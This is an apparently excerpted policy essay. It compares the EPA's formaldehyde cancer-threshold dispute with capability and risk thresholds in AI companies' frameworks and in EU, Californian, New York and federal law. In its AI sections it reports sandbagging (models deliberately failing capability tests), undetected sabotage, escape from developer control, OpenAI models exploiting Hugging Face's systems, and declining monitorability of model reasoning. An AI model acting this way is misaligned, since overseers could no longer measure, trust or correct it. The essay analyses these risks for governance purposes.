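At 0.3 ppm, the air contains about 370 micrograms of formaldehyde per cubic metre. By the IRIS unit risk, breathing that for life carries a cancer risk of about 4 in 1,000, or 40 times the EPA's presumptive limit for a factory's neighbours. The choice of method also changes the estimated risk in ordinary homes. A national survey cited in EPA's *Revised Draft Human Health Risk Assessment for Formaldehyde* (2025) found less than 46 micrograms in 95 percent of homes, and 124 in the worst. A lifetime at 46 micrograms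 would carry a risk of about 5 in 10,000 on the linear estimate, while under the new draft none of the homes would pose a cancer risk.

The immediate effects on industry would be smaller. In 2024 the EPA started from 0.5 ppm and required a threefold margin for differences between people, so short exposures above about 0.17 ppm were a concern. The draft starts from 0.3 ppm and requires no margin. Workers at recycling plants typically breathe about 0.22 ppm during a 15-minute peak, which was too much under the 2024 evaluation but would be acceptable under the draft. Inhalation by workers would no longer count as an unreasonable risk in five uses of formaldehyde, including some wood-product manufacturing. Skin contact would still count in those uses, and the agency still considers formaldehyde as a whole an unreasonable risk.

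### What happened to the rats

The case for a formaldehyde threshold starts with a well-known rat experiment published in 1983. Nearly half of the rats that breathed about 14 ppm for up to two years developed nasal cancer, compared with about 1 percent at 5.6 ppm and none at 2 ppm. A straight line from the top dose to zero would predict about 17 percent at 5.6 ppm, so the rats' risk clearly rose more steeply at higher doses.

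Cell injury could explain the bend in the dose-response curve. According to the EPA, the World Health Organization (WHO) found that cells in rats' noses divide faster at about 2 ppm and above, but not at about 1 ppm. Health Canada similarly considered the cancer risk negligible at levels too low to cause irritation or inflammation. People notice irritation at lower concentrations than it takes to injure rats' noses. If tumours require that injury, preventing irritation should also prevent tumours.

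The argument for a safe dose of formaldehyde resembles the one for chloroform, but chloroform does not appear to cause mutations, and formaldehyde does. In its 2005 guidelines, the EPA generally calls for assuming that risk rises in a straight line from zero dose for chemicals that react with DNA and directly cause mutations.

Axelrad, Joglekar, BakenRa and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Comments from Scientists, Academics, and Clinicians*. They also argue, citing the IRIS assessment, that cell injury alone cannot be the cause of the tumours. Glutaraldehyde, a related chemical, produces similar injuries in rats' noses but no nasal tumours, even after 24 months. Chlorine and hydrogen chloride also injure the nose without causing tumours there. Several irritants that do damage DNA, such as acetaldehyde, cause both injury and tumours.

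The comparison with glutaraldehyde is good evidence that formaldehyde does more than kill cells. But it does not show that mutation causes tumours without injury, since a noticeable number of tumours may require both.

### When mutation and injury work together

An invented example shows why a steep rise at high doses doesn't establish a threshold. Suppose the tumour rate depends on the number of mutations multiplied by the rate at which cells divide. Each ppm of formaldehyde raises the number of mutations by 10 percent of its natural level. Cells divide at their normal rate up to 1 ppm, but injury makes them divide ten times as fast at 10 ppm.

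At 10 ppm, there are twice as many mutations as normal and ten times as much cell division, so the tumour rate is 20 times normal. At 0.3 ppm, cell division is normal and mutations are 3 percent above their natural level, so the tumour rate is also 3 percent higher. A straight line from the normal rate at zero dose to the result at 10 ppm would predict a 57 percent increase at 0.3 ppm, which is 19 times too high. A threshold model would predict no increase, which is too low.

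Under the guidelines, if a chemical acts mainly through cell injury at high doses and through mutation at low ones, the assessor should use both methods and consider how much each mode contributes at different doses. This combined approach seems to suit formaldehyde better than a pure threshold.

Defenders of a threshold could reply that low-dose mutations may be too few to matter, or that cells repair them. Experiments with other carcinogens partly support this, because in trout and in rats fed MeIQx, tumours fell much faster than DNA damage as the dose decreased. Axelrad and colleagues quote the IRIS finding that several good studies detected chromosome changes at formaldehyde levels well below those that kill cells. These changes are evidence against the idea that nothing relevant happens at low doses, but they are not tumours and do not show the size of the risk.

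### The workers and leukaemia

The IRIS unit risk comes from a National Cancer Institute study of about 25,000 industrial workers, not from a line through the rat data, so the objection that rats' risk bends sharply upward does not apply directly. The weakness of the human evidence is that cancer of the upper throat is very rare in the United States, and only about ten workers in the study died of it. Critics have pointed out that a large share of those ten had worked at a single factory in Connecticut, where something else may have contributed.

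The small number of deaths also weakens a claim for the other side, the WHO's statement, quoted by the EPA, that people with average exposures of up to about 1 ppm have had no excess of this cancer. With so few deaths to divide between high and low exposures, a study could easily miss an excess in the low group.

In 2024 the IRIS scientists concluded that formaldehyde also causes myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood-forming cells in the bone marrow. They calculated the leukaemia risk but left it out of the final unit risk because they disagreed about how certain it was. According to ProPublica, the official estimate of the average cancer risk from formaldehyde in outdoor air is 20 in a million, and including leukaemia raises it to 77 in a million.

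Nobody knows how formaldehyde could cause leukaemia. The gas reacts with almost the first tissue it touches, and very little of it seems to travel beyond the nose and airways. When rats breathed formaldehyde labelled with heavy isotopes to distinguish it from the formaldehyde their bodies make, researchers found it attached to DNA in the nose but not in the bone marrow. This is a serious reason to doubt that formaldehyde causes leukaemia, although some indirect route remains possible.

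The EPA's draft deals with leukaemia poorly. The EPA argues that irritation comes before injury, and injury before cancer, in the tissue that the gas touches. This argument doesn't cover the bone marrow, so if formaldehyde does cause leukaemia, preventing irritation might not prevent it. The EPA could reasonably have said that the evidence of a link is too weak, but it kept the statement that studies have associated formaldehyde with leukaemia and said only that the findings were "not sufficient to develop quantitative estimates of cancer risk". Under the guidelines, an unknown mode of action is a reason to use the straight line.

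### What the advisers said

The EPA presents the draft as following its scientific advisers. The Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals reviewed the agency's earlier draft in May 2024, and its members disagreed about whether there is a threshold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Formaldehyde Exposure Warrants Broader Review, Advisers Tell EPA* (2024). In its final report, the committee called the agency's documents comprehensive but suggested another way to calculate cancer risk, according to Borst's *Expert panel casts doubt on EPA's formaldehyde review* (2024).

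Many members of one panel thought that formaldehyde causes cancer mainly through processes other than mutation, though a minority agreed with the EPA's scientists that mutation contributes. The panel's report said that most of the information presented at the meeting favoured a threshold, and it advised against using the IRIS unit risk. A second panel, the Human Studies Review Board, suggested that the level that causes irritation could serve as a lower bound for the levels that cause other harmful effects.

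A National Academies committee had reached a different view in 2023. It found sufficient evidence to assume that mutation is involved in these cancers in people, and considered the unit risk based on human data appropriate. The EPA now plays down this review because the committee did not assess the hazard itself. The agency also notes that the committee sharply criticised how IRIS had handled one study. But that study concerned irritation in people living in mobile homes, so the criticism has little bearing on how formaldehyde causes cancer.

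The EPA did not invent the threshold approach, though some of its critics' language suggests it did. However, the agency overstates the agreement behind the approach. The chemicals committee said the agency "could consider" using irritation as a basis for protecting against cancer, which is weaker than a finding that 0.3 ppm protects against it. The EPA says it needs no further peer review because it is carrying out earlier recommendations, but no panel appears to have reviewed 0.3 ppm with no safety factor as a safe level for cancer.

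Both sides also accuse each other of political or financial bias. The EPA says that between 2021 and January 2025 the chemicals office's leaders directed staff to use the IRIS values. ProPublica reports that two of the office's current leaders, Nancy Beck and Lynn Dekleva, used to work for the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group, and that Dekleva argued for a threshold on its behalf in 2022. The EPA says its ethics office approved their involvement. Axelrad and colleagues say some of the 2024 advisers also had financial ties to the industry. These interests are a good reason for an independent review of the new value, but they don't show that the case for a threshold is wrong.

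The American Chemistry Council argues that the advisers found numerous scientific failings in the 2024 draft. The American Wood Council's *EPA Changes Course on Formaldehyde Risk Analysis* calls the IRIS assessment outdated and says that 0.3 ppm is in line with European and other international precedents. That is true of workplaces, where the European Union's eight-hour limit is also 0.3 ppm, but the EPA would apply the value to everyone, including children at home. The WHO accepts a threshold for cancer, but its recommended limit for indoor air is 0.1 milligrams per cubic metre, or about 0.08 ppm, which is almost four times stricter than the EPA's draft value.

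### Is 0.3 ppm low enough?

The draft value comes from experiments in which volunteers sat in chambers and breathed formaldehyde for a few hours. In one, people with sensitive noses reported more irritation at 0.3 ppm when the experimenters added short peaks of 0.6 ppm. The EPA chose 0.3 ppm because, it says, none of the studies found any effect from constant exposure at 0.5 ppm or below.

A 1983 study by Andersen and Mølhave, listed in the agency's own table, contradicts this. Volunteers exposed to 0.24 and 0.4 ppm reported no discomfort in the first two hours but did report it in the next three. The EPA may have reasons to discount this result, but it gives none in the notice. The result also weakens the agency's argument that irritation depends mainly on concentration and not on time. The agency uses that argument to justify applying a value from short experiments to a lifetime of exposure.

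California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA, 2026) objects to the value on similar grounds. It points out that one of the main studies used 41 healthy adults aged 20 to 40. The researchers included people with sensitive noses, but they measured sensitivity with carbon dioxide instead of formaldehyde. OEHHA also cites a study that found more nose and throat irritation in adults and children exposed to more than about 0.065 ppm. It adds that temporary, subjective irritation is a poor guide to cancer risk, which depends on the length of exposure as well as the concentration.

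The EPA can answer part of this. Both of its panels advised it to reduce the usual tenfold allowance for differences between people, and one thought no allowance was necessary for irritation. Younger people tend to be more sensitive to irritation than older ones, so young volunteers were suitable to test. The gas also acts where it first touches the body, so differences in metabolism matter less.

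These reasons support a small allowance when the purpose is to prevent irritation, but they do not show that people are equally resistant to cancer. For the injuries that may lead to cancer, the draft relies largely on rat studies, in which about 1 ppm had no effect. Dividing this by the traditional safety factor of 100 gives 0.01 ppm, 30 times lower than the EPA's value. The EPA's margin of about three is small for extrapolating from laboratory rats to the whole American population, although a factor of 100 may be excessive for a gas that acts on contact.

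### From one rat to a varied population

A mode of action explains how tumours arise, but not how sensitive the most sensitive person is. Laboratory rats are genetically similar, live in similar cages and breathe clean air, whereas some people smoke, have chronic sinus infections or work with other irritants. Cells in these people's noses may already be dying and regrowing, so a little formaldehyde could add to an injury instead of starting one. The same argument from background exposure supports a straight line for other carcinogens. The 2005 guidelines reflect it by calling for a linear method when people's existing exposures are near the doses that set off key events.

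The same problem arises with chloroform. Heavy drinking increases the amount of the enzyme that turns chloroform into phosgene, so a dose that is harmless to most people might injure a heavy drinker's liver. The EPA's factor of 100 allows for such differences, although nobody can show that it is large enough for everyone. The formaldehyde draft adopts a threshold but removes the allowance for human variation, without which a threshold from a small study is not plausible as a safe level for a population.

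The accepted modes of action therefore give reason to think that risk falls much faster than the dose, but they do not prove that it reaches zero for every person. Whether it does matters a great deal for formaldehyde, because the margin below the injurious dose is smaller and there is evidence of mutation, but is less important in practice for chloroform, where the margin is large.

### Who has to prove it?

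Under the guidelines, an assessor must use the linear default unless they can establish a nonlinear mode of action. The EPA's chemicals office has in effect reversed this burden of proof for formaldehyde by adopting a threshold while the agency's IRIS program and the National Academies still support a role for mutation. Axelrad and colleagues complain that the draft never mentions the guidelines. The EPA may depart from these nonbinding guidelines for new scientific or policy reasons, but it should explain why.

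There are two good reasons to put the burden of proof on those who want a threshold. Companies that sell a chemical have the money and the incentive to study how it works, while the people who breathe it usually have neither. A mistaken threshold is also hard to discover, because studies rarely detect a small increase in cancer, whereas a company knows what an unnecessarily strict limit costs it.

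Regulators could demand so much proof that no chemical ever qualifies. But chloroform has met the standard, and the 2000 court ruling prevents the EPA from asking for endless further research once it has accepted a finding. A regulator who still has doubts does not have to treat either model as certain. If she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that formaldehyde has a threshold above the levels in homes, and a 20 percent chance that the linear estimate is right, the expected risk at 46 micrograms is about 1 in 10,000, which is a fifth of the linear estimate but still large enough to consider.

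The decision may affect other chemicals. Tracey Woodruff, a former EPA scientist who signed the academic comments, told ProPublica that companies want every carcinogen treated as having a threshold. The EPA is also evaluating 1,3-butadiene and 1,2-dichloroethane, both used to make plastics, and critics quoted in Bloomberg Law's *EPA's Formaldehyde Proposal Offers Clue for Future Carcinogens* (2025) expect it to use similar methods again. Once the agency issues a final rule based on one of these evaluations, states generally cannot set their own protections against the same risks.

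The EPA took comments on the formaldehyde draft until 2 February 2026. The National Law Review later described the draft as still under consideration, and the agency does not appear to have finalized it by early December, so the December 2024 evaluation, with its linear cancer estimate, remains the final one. The EPA still has to write a rule to address the unreasonable risk it found. The Toxic Substances Control Act also requires the "best available science". If the agency bases the rule on the threshold, opponents can therefore make much the same argument that the chlorine industry made against a goal of zero.

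## Is there a safe level of AI capability?

Toxicologists agree on how to measure a dose of formaldehyde, even though they dispute whether it has a threshold. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have no agreed way to measure capability, meaning what an AI system can do. They fear that a capable enough system could help someone make a biological weapon, attack critical computer systems, or act against the people running it, so several have named capability levels at which they will take stronger precautions.

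The comparison with carcinogens is the author's own, and the companies' policies do not make it. It pairs these parts:

| Carcinogen | AI system |
|---|---|
| Dose | Capability |
| Share of people who get cancer | Chance of a catastrophe |
| Other causes of the same cancer | What attackers can already do without the system |
| Dose below which the chemical harms nobody | Capability below which the system adds no risk |
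| Margin of safety | Gap between the system's capability and a dangerous level |

### Where duties begin

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets four in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026. One covers systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons. At that level, Anthropic filters dangerous requests and protects the model against theft. Another covers AI research, and Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress.

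OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

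Such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Whether the European and Californian laws cover a model depends partly on its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. As enacted, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", and California's SB 53 covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10^26. Under the EU law, a company can argue that its model does not carry that risk, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold that do.

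These rules mostly mark where developers' duties begin. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI began applying its Critical safeguards to a model called Astra, explaining that it could not "rule out" that Astra was Critical. It confirmed the rating only in September. Anthropic has also changed its duties for the same capability. Its first policy required stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and operate independently. In October 2024 it decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, would not require those safeguards but would prompt more tests and faster preparation of stronger safeguards.

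A serious incident also occurred before any OpenAI model had a Critical rating, so danger must start below that level. OpenAI models exploited the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI then suspended many research runs and tightened its controls.

The Clean Air Act's nearest equivalent to a safe level is a risk of 1 in a million, which triggers a review of further controls. Risks below that level aren't necessarily harmless. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert meeting, similarly treats thresholds as a way to impose order on a "messy continuum".

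### A model that cannot help

There is still a good case that real thresholds exist, because a model that cannot help with any step of an attack does not add to the risk of that attack.

A model that gives attackers a little help may barely increase their chance of success. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a group has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each of the first four but only a 1 in 1,000 chance at the fifth. Its chance of completing the attack is 0.9⁴ × 0.001, or about 1 in 1,500. A model that guarantees success at the four easy steps raises this only to 1 in 1,000. If a model instead helps only with the fifth step, and raises the chance of success there to 10 percent, the overall chance becomes about 1 in 15.

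Risk in this example stays nearly flat until the model can help with the hard step. If the group had no chance of completing that step, help with the others would add no risk. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons rests on similar reasoning. It covers systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier.

Anthropic also accepts a model's inability to do harm as evidence that it is safe. It writes that when sabotage by an AI system is only just plausible, the case that a model is safe may "rely heavily on capability limitations".

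It is hard to prove that a model can't do something. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) notes that capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer) makes the same point and adds that a highly capable model may deliberately do badly on a test.

If a model fails a task 1,000 times, the statistics used when no rats in a study develop tumours imply that its success rate is below about 3 in 1,000. That limit applies only to the instructions and tools used in the test, and somebody may later find a better way to use the model. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the chance of a serious underestimate was low. By February 2026, it was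 reporting that it had become "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked (Anthropic, 2026).

Leading models can already give substantial help with cyberattacks. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them.

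### The same model in different hands

People respond differently to a milligram of chloroform, but the amount is the same for everyone. What an AI model can do depends much more on its surroundings. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that Astra can attack well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". The same model is much less dangerous without an internet connection or a way to run code, which is why OpenAI isolated its research systems after the Hugging Face incident.

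The risk from a model also depends on who uses it. Anthropic's first weapons threshold concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Its second concerns a team that might have millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates. A model could help the first group a great deal and not help the second at all, because the team already has the knowledge it provides. Filters can make a capable model safer, but users may find ways around them, and a thief who copies the model can remove them.

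Other companies' models complicate the question further. If five companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own would change little, because attackers would use one of the other four. Together they may still have created a large risk. Anthropic allows itself this kind of argument, which it calls marginal risk analysis, but says it will also acknowledge the absolute risk. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and an independent trust must approve the risk report.

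This resembles the EPA's practice of judging each category of benzene source separately. But under the linear model, benzene from a second factory adds to a neighbour's risk no matter how much the first emits, whereas a second AI model with the same abilities may be of little extra use to an attacker who already has the first.

The additivity argument holds that if a process is already causing harm, even a small addition to it has no safe level. This argument applies better to some AI risks than to others. Suppose criminals cause 200 serious computer outages a year, and an AI model makes them 1 percent more productive. We would expect two more outages a year, although no test of the model would detect the increase and no investigator could identify the extra two.

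OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High capabilities, which "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", from Critical ones, which could open "unprecedented new pathways". Additivity applies most clearly to High capabilities, where people are already doing the harm. It is weaker for an attack that nobody is close to carrying out, since a little help may still not be enough for anyone to succeed.

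The argument also assumes that a higher dose never reduces harm. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. OpenAI hopes defenders will find the flaws before attackers do. Greater capability could then mean fewer successful attacks, much as hormesis would mean that a small dose of a carcinogen prevents cancer. Such a benefit is more plausible for cybersecurity than for carcinogens, but OpenAI doesn't estimate whether attackers or defenders gain more. The possibility also gives little reassurance about biological weapons, because vaccinating a population takes longer than repairing a program.

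### Extrapolating up instead of down

Estimates of cancer risk at low doses extrapolate from tumours counted at high doses. The chloroform curves gave different risks for tiny doses, but all of them had to pass near the tumour counts at high doses and reach zero added risk at zero dose.

Catastrophic AI risk has no such upper point, because no AI system has caused a catastrophe. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Forecasters have to extrapolate upward from systems that have caused lesser harm, or none, to more capable ones that nobody has built. They do not know at what capability the risk becomes large, or whether it ever does.

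The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about whether any level of AI capability is safe. If the risk had been 50 percent a year since OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022, the world would still have had about a 6 percent chance of getting through four years unharmed, and at 5 percent a year the chance would have been 81 percent. For most of that time the models were much weaker than Astra, so even a longer period without a catastrophe would be poor evidence about the period that follows.

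Some experts at the OECD meeting said the lack of past incidents makes it hard to set limits for AI like those for nuclear power and aviation. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to wait for a long record. But nuclear engineers could combine the known failure rates of components, and AI developers have no comparable list of parts and how they fail.

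Smaller harms could supply some of the missing data. Caputo and colleagues expect minor cyberattacks to come before major ones, because attackers will breach weakly protected systems before well-protected ones. Existing reporting channels should then show how the harm is growing. The Hugging Face incident provides this kind of evidence.

This will not work for every risk. According to Anthropic's policy, sabotage by an AI system would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible. A record that shows no sabotage could therefore mean either that none happened or that it succeeded.

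### Looking for a unit

A regulator can estimate the cancer risk from benzene by multiplying its concentration by its unit risk, but AI capability has no single unit. A model may be excellent at finding software flaws and poor at planning laboratory work, and its score on one test does not convert into a score on another.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity as a common measure for comparing models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. OpenAI uses the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives his values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

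Perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model useful or dangerous. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning does not lower it, though such reasoning can greatly improve a model's answers. It also doesn't reflect the model's tools or safeguards. Most importantly, perplexity measures prediction, not harm. Nobody has measured how much a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would add to the chance of catastrophe, so perplexity has no equivalent of a unit risk.

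It may still be a better measure than training compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, who argues this because much recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Anthropic's policy uses an illustration in which efficiency triples every year. At that rate, two years after a model was trained with 10^26 operations, a company could match it with a ninth as many, about 1.1 × 10^25, and the new model would fall below California's cut-off.

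A compute cut-off can be useful for deciding whom to regulate, because a company knows before training begins roughly how much compute it will use. But it is a poor measure of danger, much as a factory's size is a poor guide to how potent its emissions are.

### Does the risk rise gradually or abruptly?

Some measured abilities have risen quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in breaking into practice computer systems, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November.

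Perplexity shows a similar acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis of 13 OpenAI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. The data come from one company and one sample of code, so they may not describe the whole field.

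Steady improvement in a model's accuracy per step can also produce a sudden jump in the tasks it can complete. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task about once in 200 attempts. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 60 percent of the time. A test that records only completed tasks would show little progress before the jump.

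An abrupt rise in AI capability need not cause an abrupt rise in harm. Attackers differ in skill, money and patience, so they need different amounts of help. As models improve, more attackers succeed, and total harm may rise fairly smoothly. Similarly, people have different thresholds for a chemical, which can produce a gradual dose-response curve across a city's population. A smooth rise is most plausible for cybercrime, which has many attackers and many targets.

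A gradual rise in risk is less plausible for AI that automates AI research, where one company's system could change the risk on its own. Anthropic designed its research threshold to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. It warns that the other threats it considers could then develop very quickly. Anthropic has revised the definition twice in 2026 and admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". The evidence therefore supports a gradual rise for some risks but gives no reason to assume one for all of them.

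How useful a margin of safety would be depends on whether the rise is gradual. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure that combines the amount of compute with how efficiently it is used. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer needed to be. Toxicologists' safety factor of 100 was also arbitrary, but it did not have to allow for a chemical becoming more potent during testing. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months.

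OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. A developer that could not show this would have to stop, so Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, goes too far in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

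OpenAI wants the first check to be how well people can monitor a model. According to InfoQ, OpenAI's own report on Astra describes a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model by reading its written reasoning.

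## Can a law set a number for catastrophic AI risk?

A risk threshold states a probability and severity of harm that an AI system must not exceed, whereas a capability threshold describes what a model can do but not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed such risk limits. For example, a company might promise not to raise the chance of a cyberattack that does a given amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points.

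Other industries already have such limits. American aviation rules allow at most a 1 in a billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, British practice is to lower the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which is close to ALARA.

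Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for wanting risk thresholds in AI too. Separate thresholds for hacking and for weapons may permit very different levels of risk without anyone noticing, whereas a risk threshold measures both dangers in the same units. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

They nevertheless recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model, and using risk thresholds to help choose them. There have been few incidents, so estimates of AI risk depend mostly on modelling and expert judgement, while tests of what a model can do are more reliable. Exceeding the risk threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. If risk estimates became more reliable, the risk threshold could play a larger part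 in release decisions.

### From a number to a test

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could translate the risk it tolerates into things it can measure, including the model's performance on dangerous tasks and how well the company's safeguards work. For a given tolerance, a model that performs better on those tasks requires better safeguards.

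Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance a year that somebody uses a certain model to carry out a biological attack. Analysts think that ten groups a year would try. Experts then estimate how much a model with a given test score would add to each group's chance of success:

| Added chance of success per group | Yearly risk without safeguards | Share of attempts the safeguards must stop |
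|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10 | 99% |

If the company could not make its safeguards good enough, Campos and colleagues would have it halt development until it could.

The company can measure the test score and, less easily, the share of attempts its safeguards stop, but not how many groups would try. If a hundred would, even the weakest model in the table exceeds the limit tenfold, and testing the model wouldn't reveal the mistake. To link test scores to harm, Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts. A panel might decide which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points.

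### What the laws require

None of the main laws and bills on catastrophic AI risk states a maximum probability. They define a catastrophe by its size and describe its likelihood in words.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. A company that signs it must define measurable tiers for each risk, based mainly on what its models can do, and explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case tests underestimate a model or the model improves after testing. Like the Clean Air Act, which also requires a margin of safety, the Code doesn't say how large the margin should be. The Code is formally voluntary, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*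 reports that the European Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow it.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must include the thresholds that the company uses to identify catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The law does not cap this risk, so a company with lax thresholds could comply by publishing and following them.

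New York's legislature went further in June 2025 by passing the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's.

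At the federal level, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to defining an acceptable risk. Under this bill, a company's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Unlike the EPA's two-step test for air pollutants, the bill sets no ceiling on risk, so large enough benefits could justify any risk. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027.

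Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which Politico published in October 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

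"Imminent" describes when a harm might happen, not how large or likely it is. A model with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the next decade might not count as an imminent risk, while one about to cause a billion-dollar computer failure would. The FRONTIER Act also uses the word for its emergency powers, but defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this requires the risk to be present, but the harm could be years away.

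### Who has to prove it?

The laws and bills differ more in whom they make responsible for the decision:

| Law or bill | Who sets the acceptable level | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, which must justify its criteria to the Commission's AI Office | The developer must show that its risks meet its criteria before it goes ahead |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody; the developer chooses its own thresholds | The state must prove that the developer broke the law, for example by ignoring its framework |
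| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Nobody, as in California | The state must prove a violation, as in California |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress, in words; licensed outside assessors apply them | The largest developers must satisfy an assessor; the Commerce Secretary must justify an emergency suspension |
| Anthropic's draft | Congress, in words; a federal court applies them | The Commerce Department must convince the court that the risk is imminent |

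When nobody can estimate a risk well, whoever has the burden of proof will usually lose. Suppose experts put a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. A developer that had to prove the risk was below 1 in 10,000 would fail, and so would a government that had to prove it was above that. A law with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would therefore keep the model off the market if the developer had the burden of proof, but allow it if the government did.

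*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) found that in nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, government agencies generally decide how much risk is acceptable and companies must show that they meet the standard. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues for the same principle in AI, with governments, academics and civil society helping to set the thresholds. The 1980 benzene ruling is an exception, because it required OSHA to prove a significant risk before tightening a limit. But OSHA could calculate that risk from workers who had already developed leukaemia.

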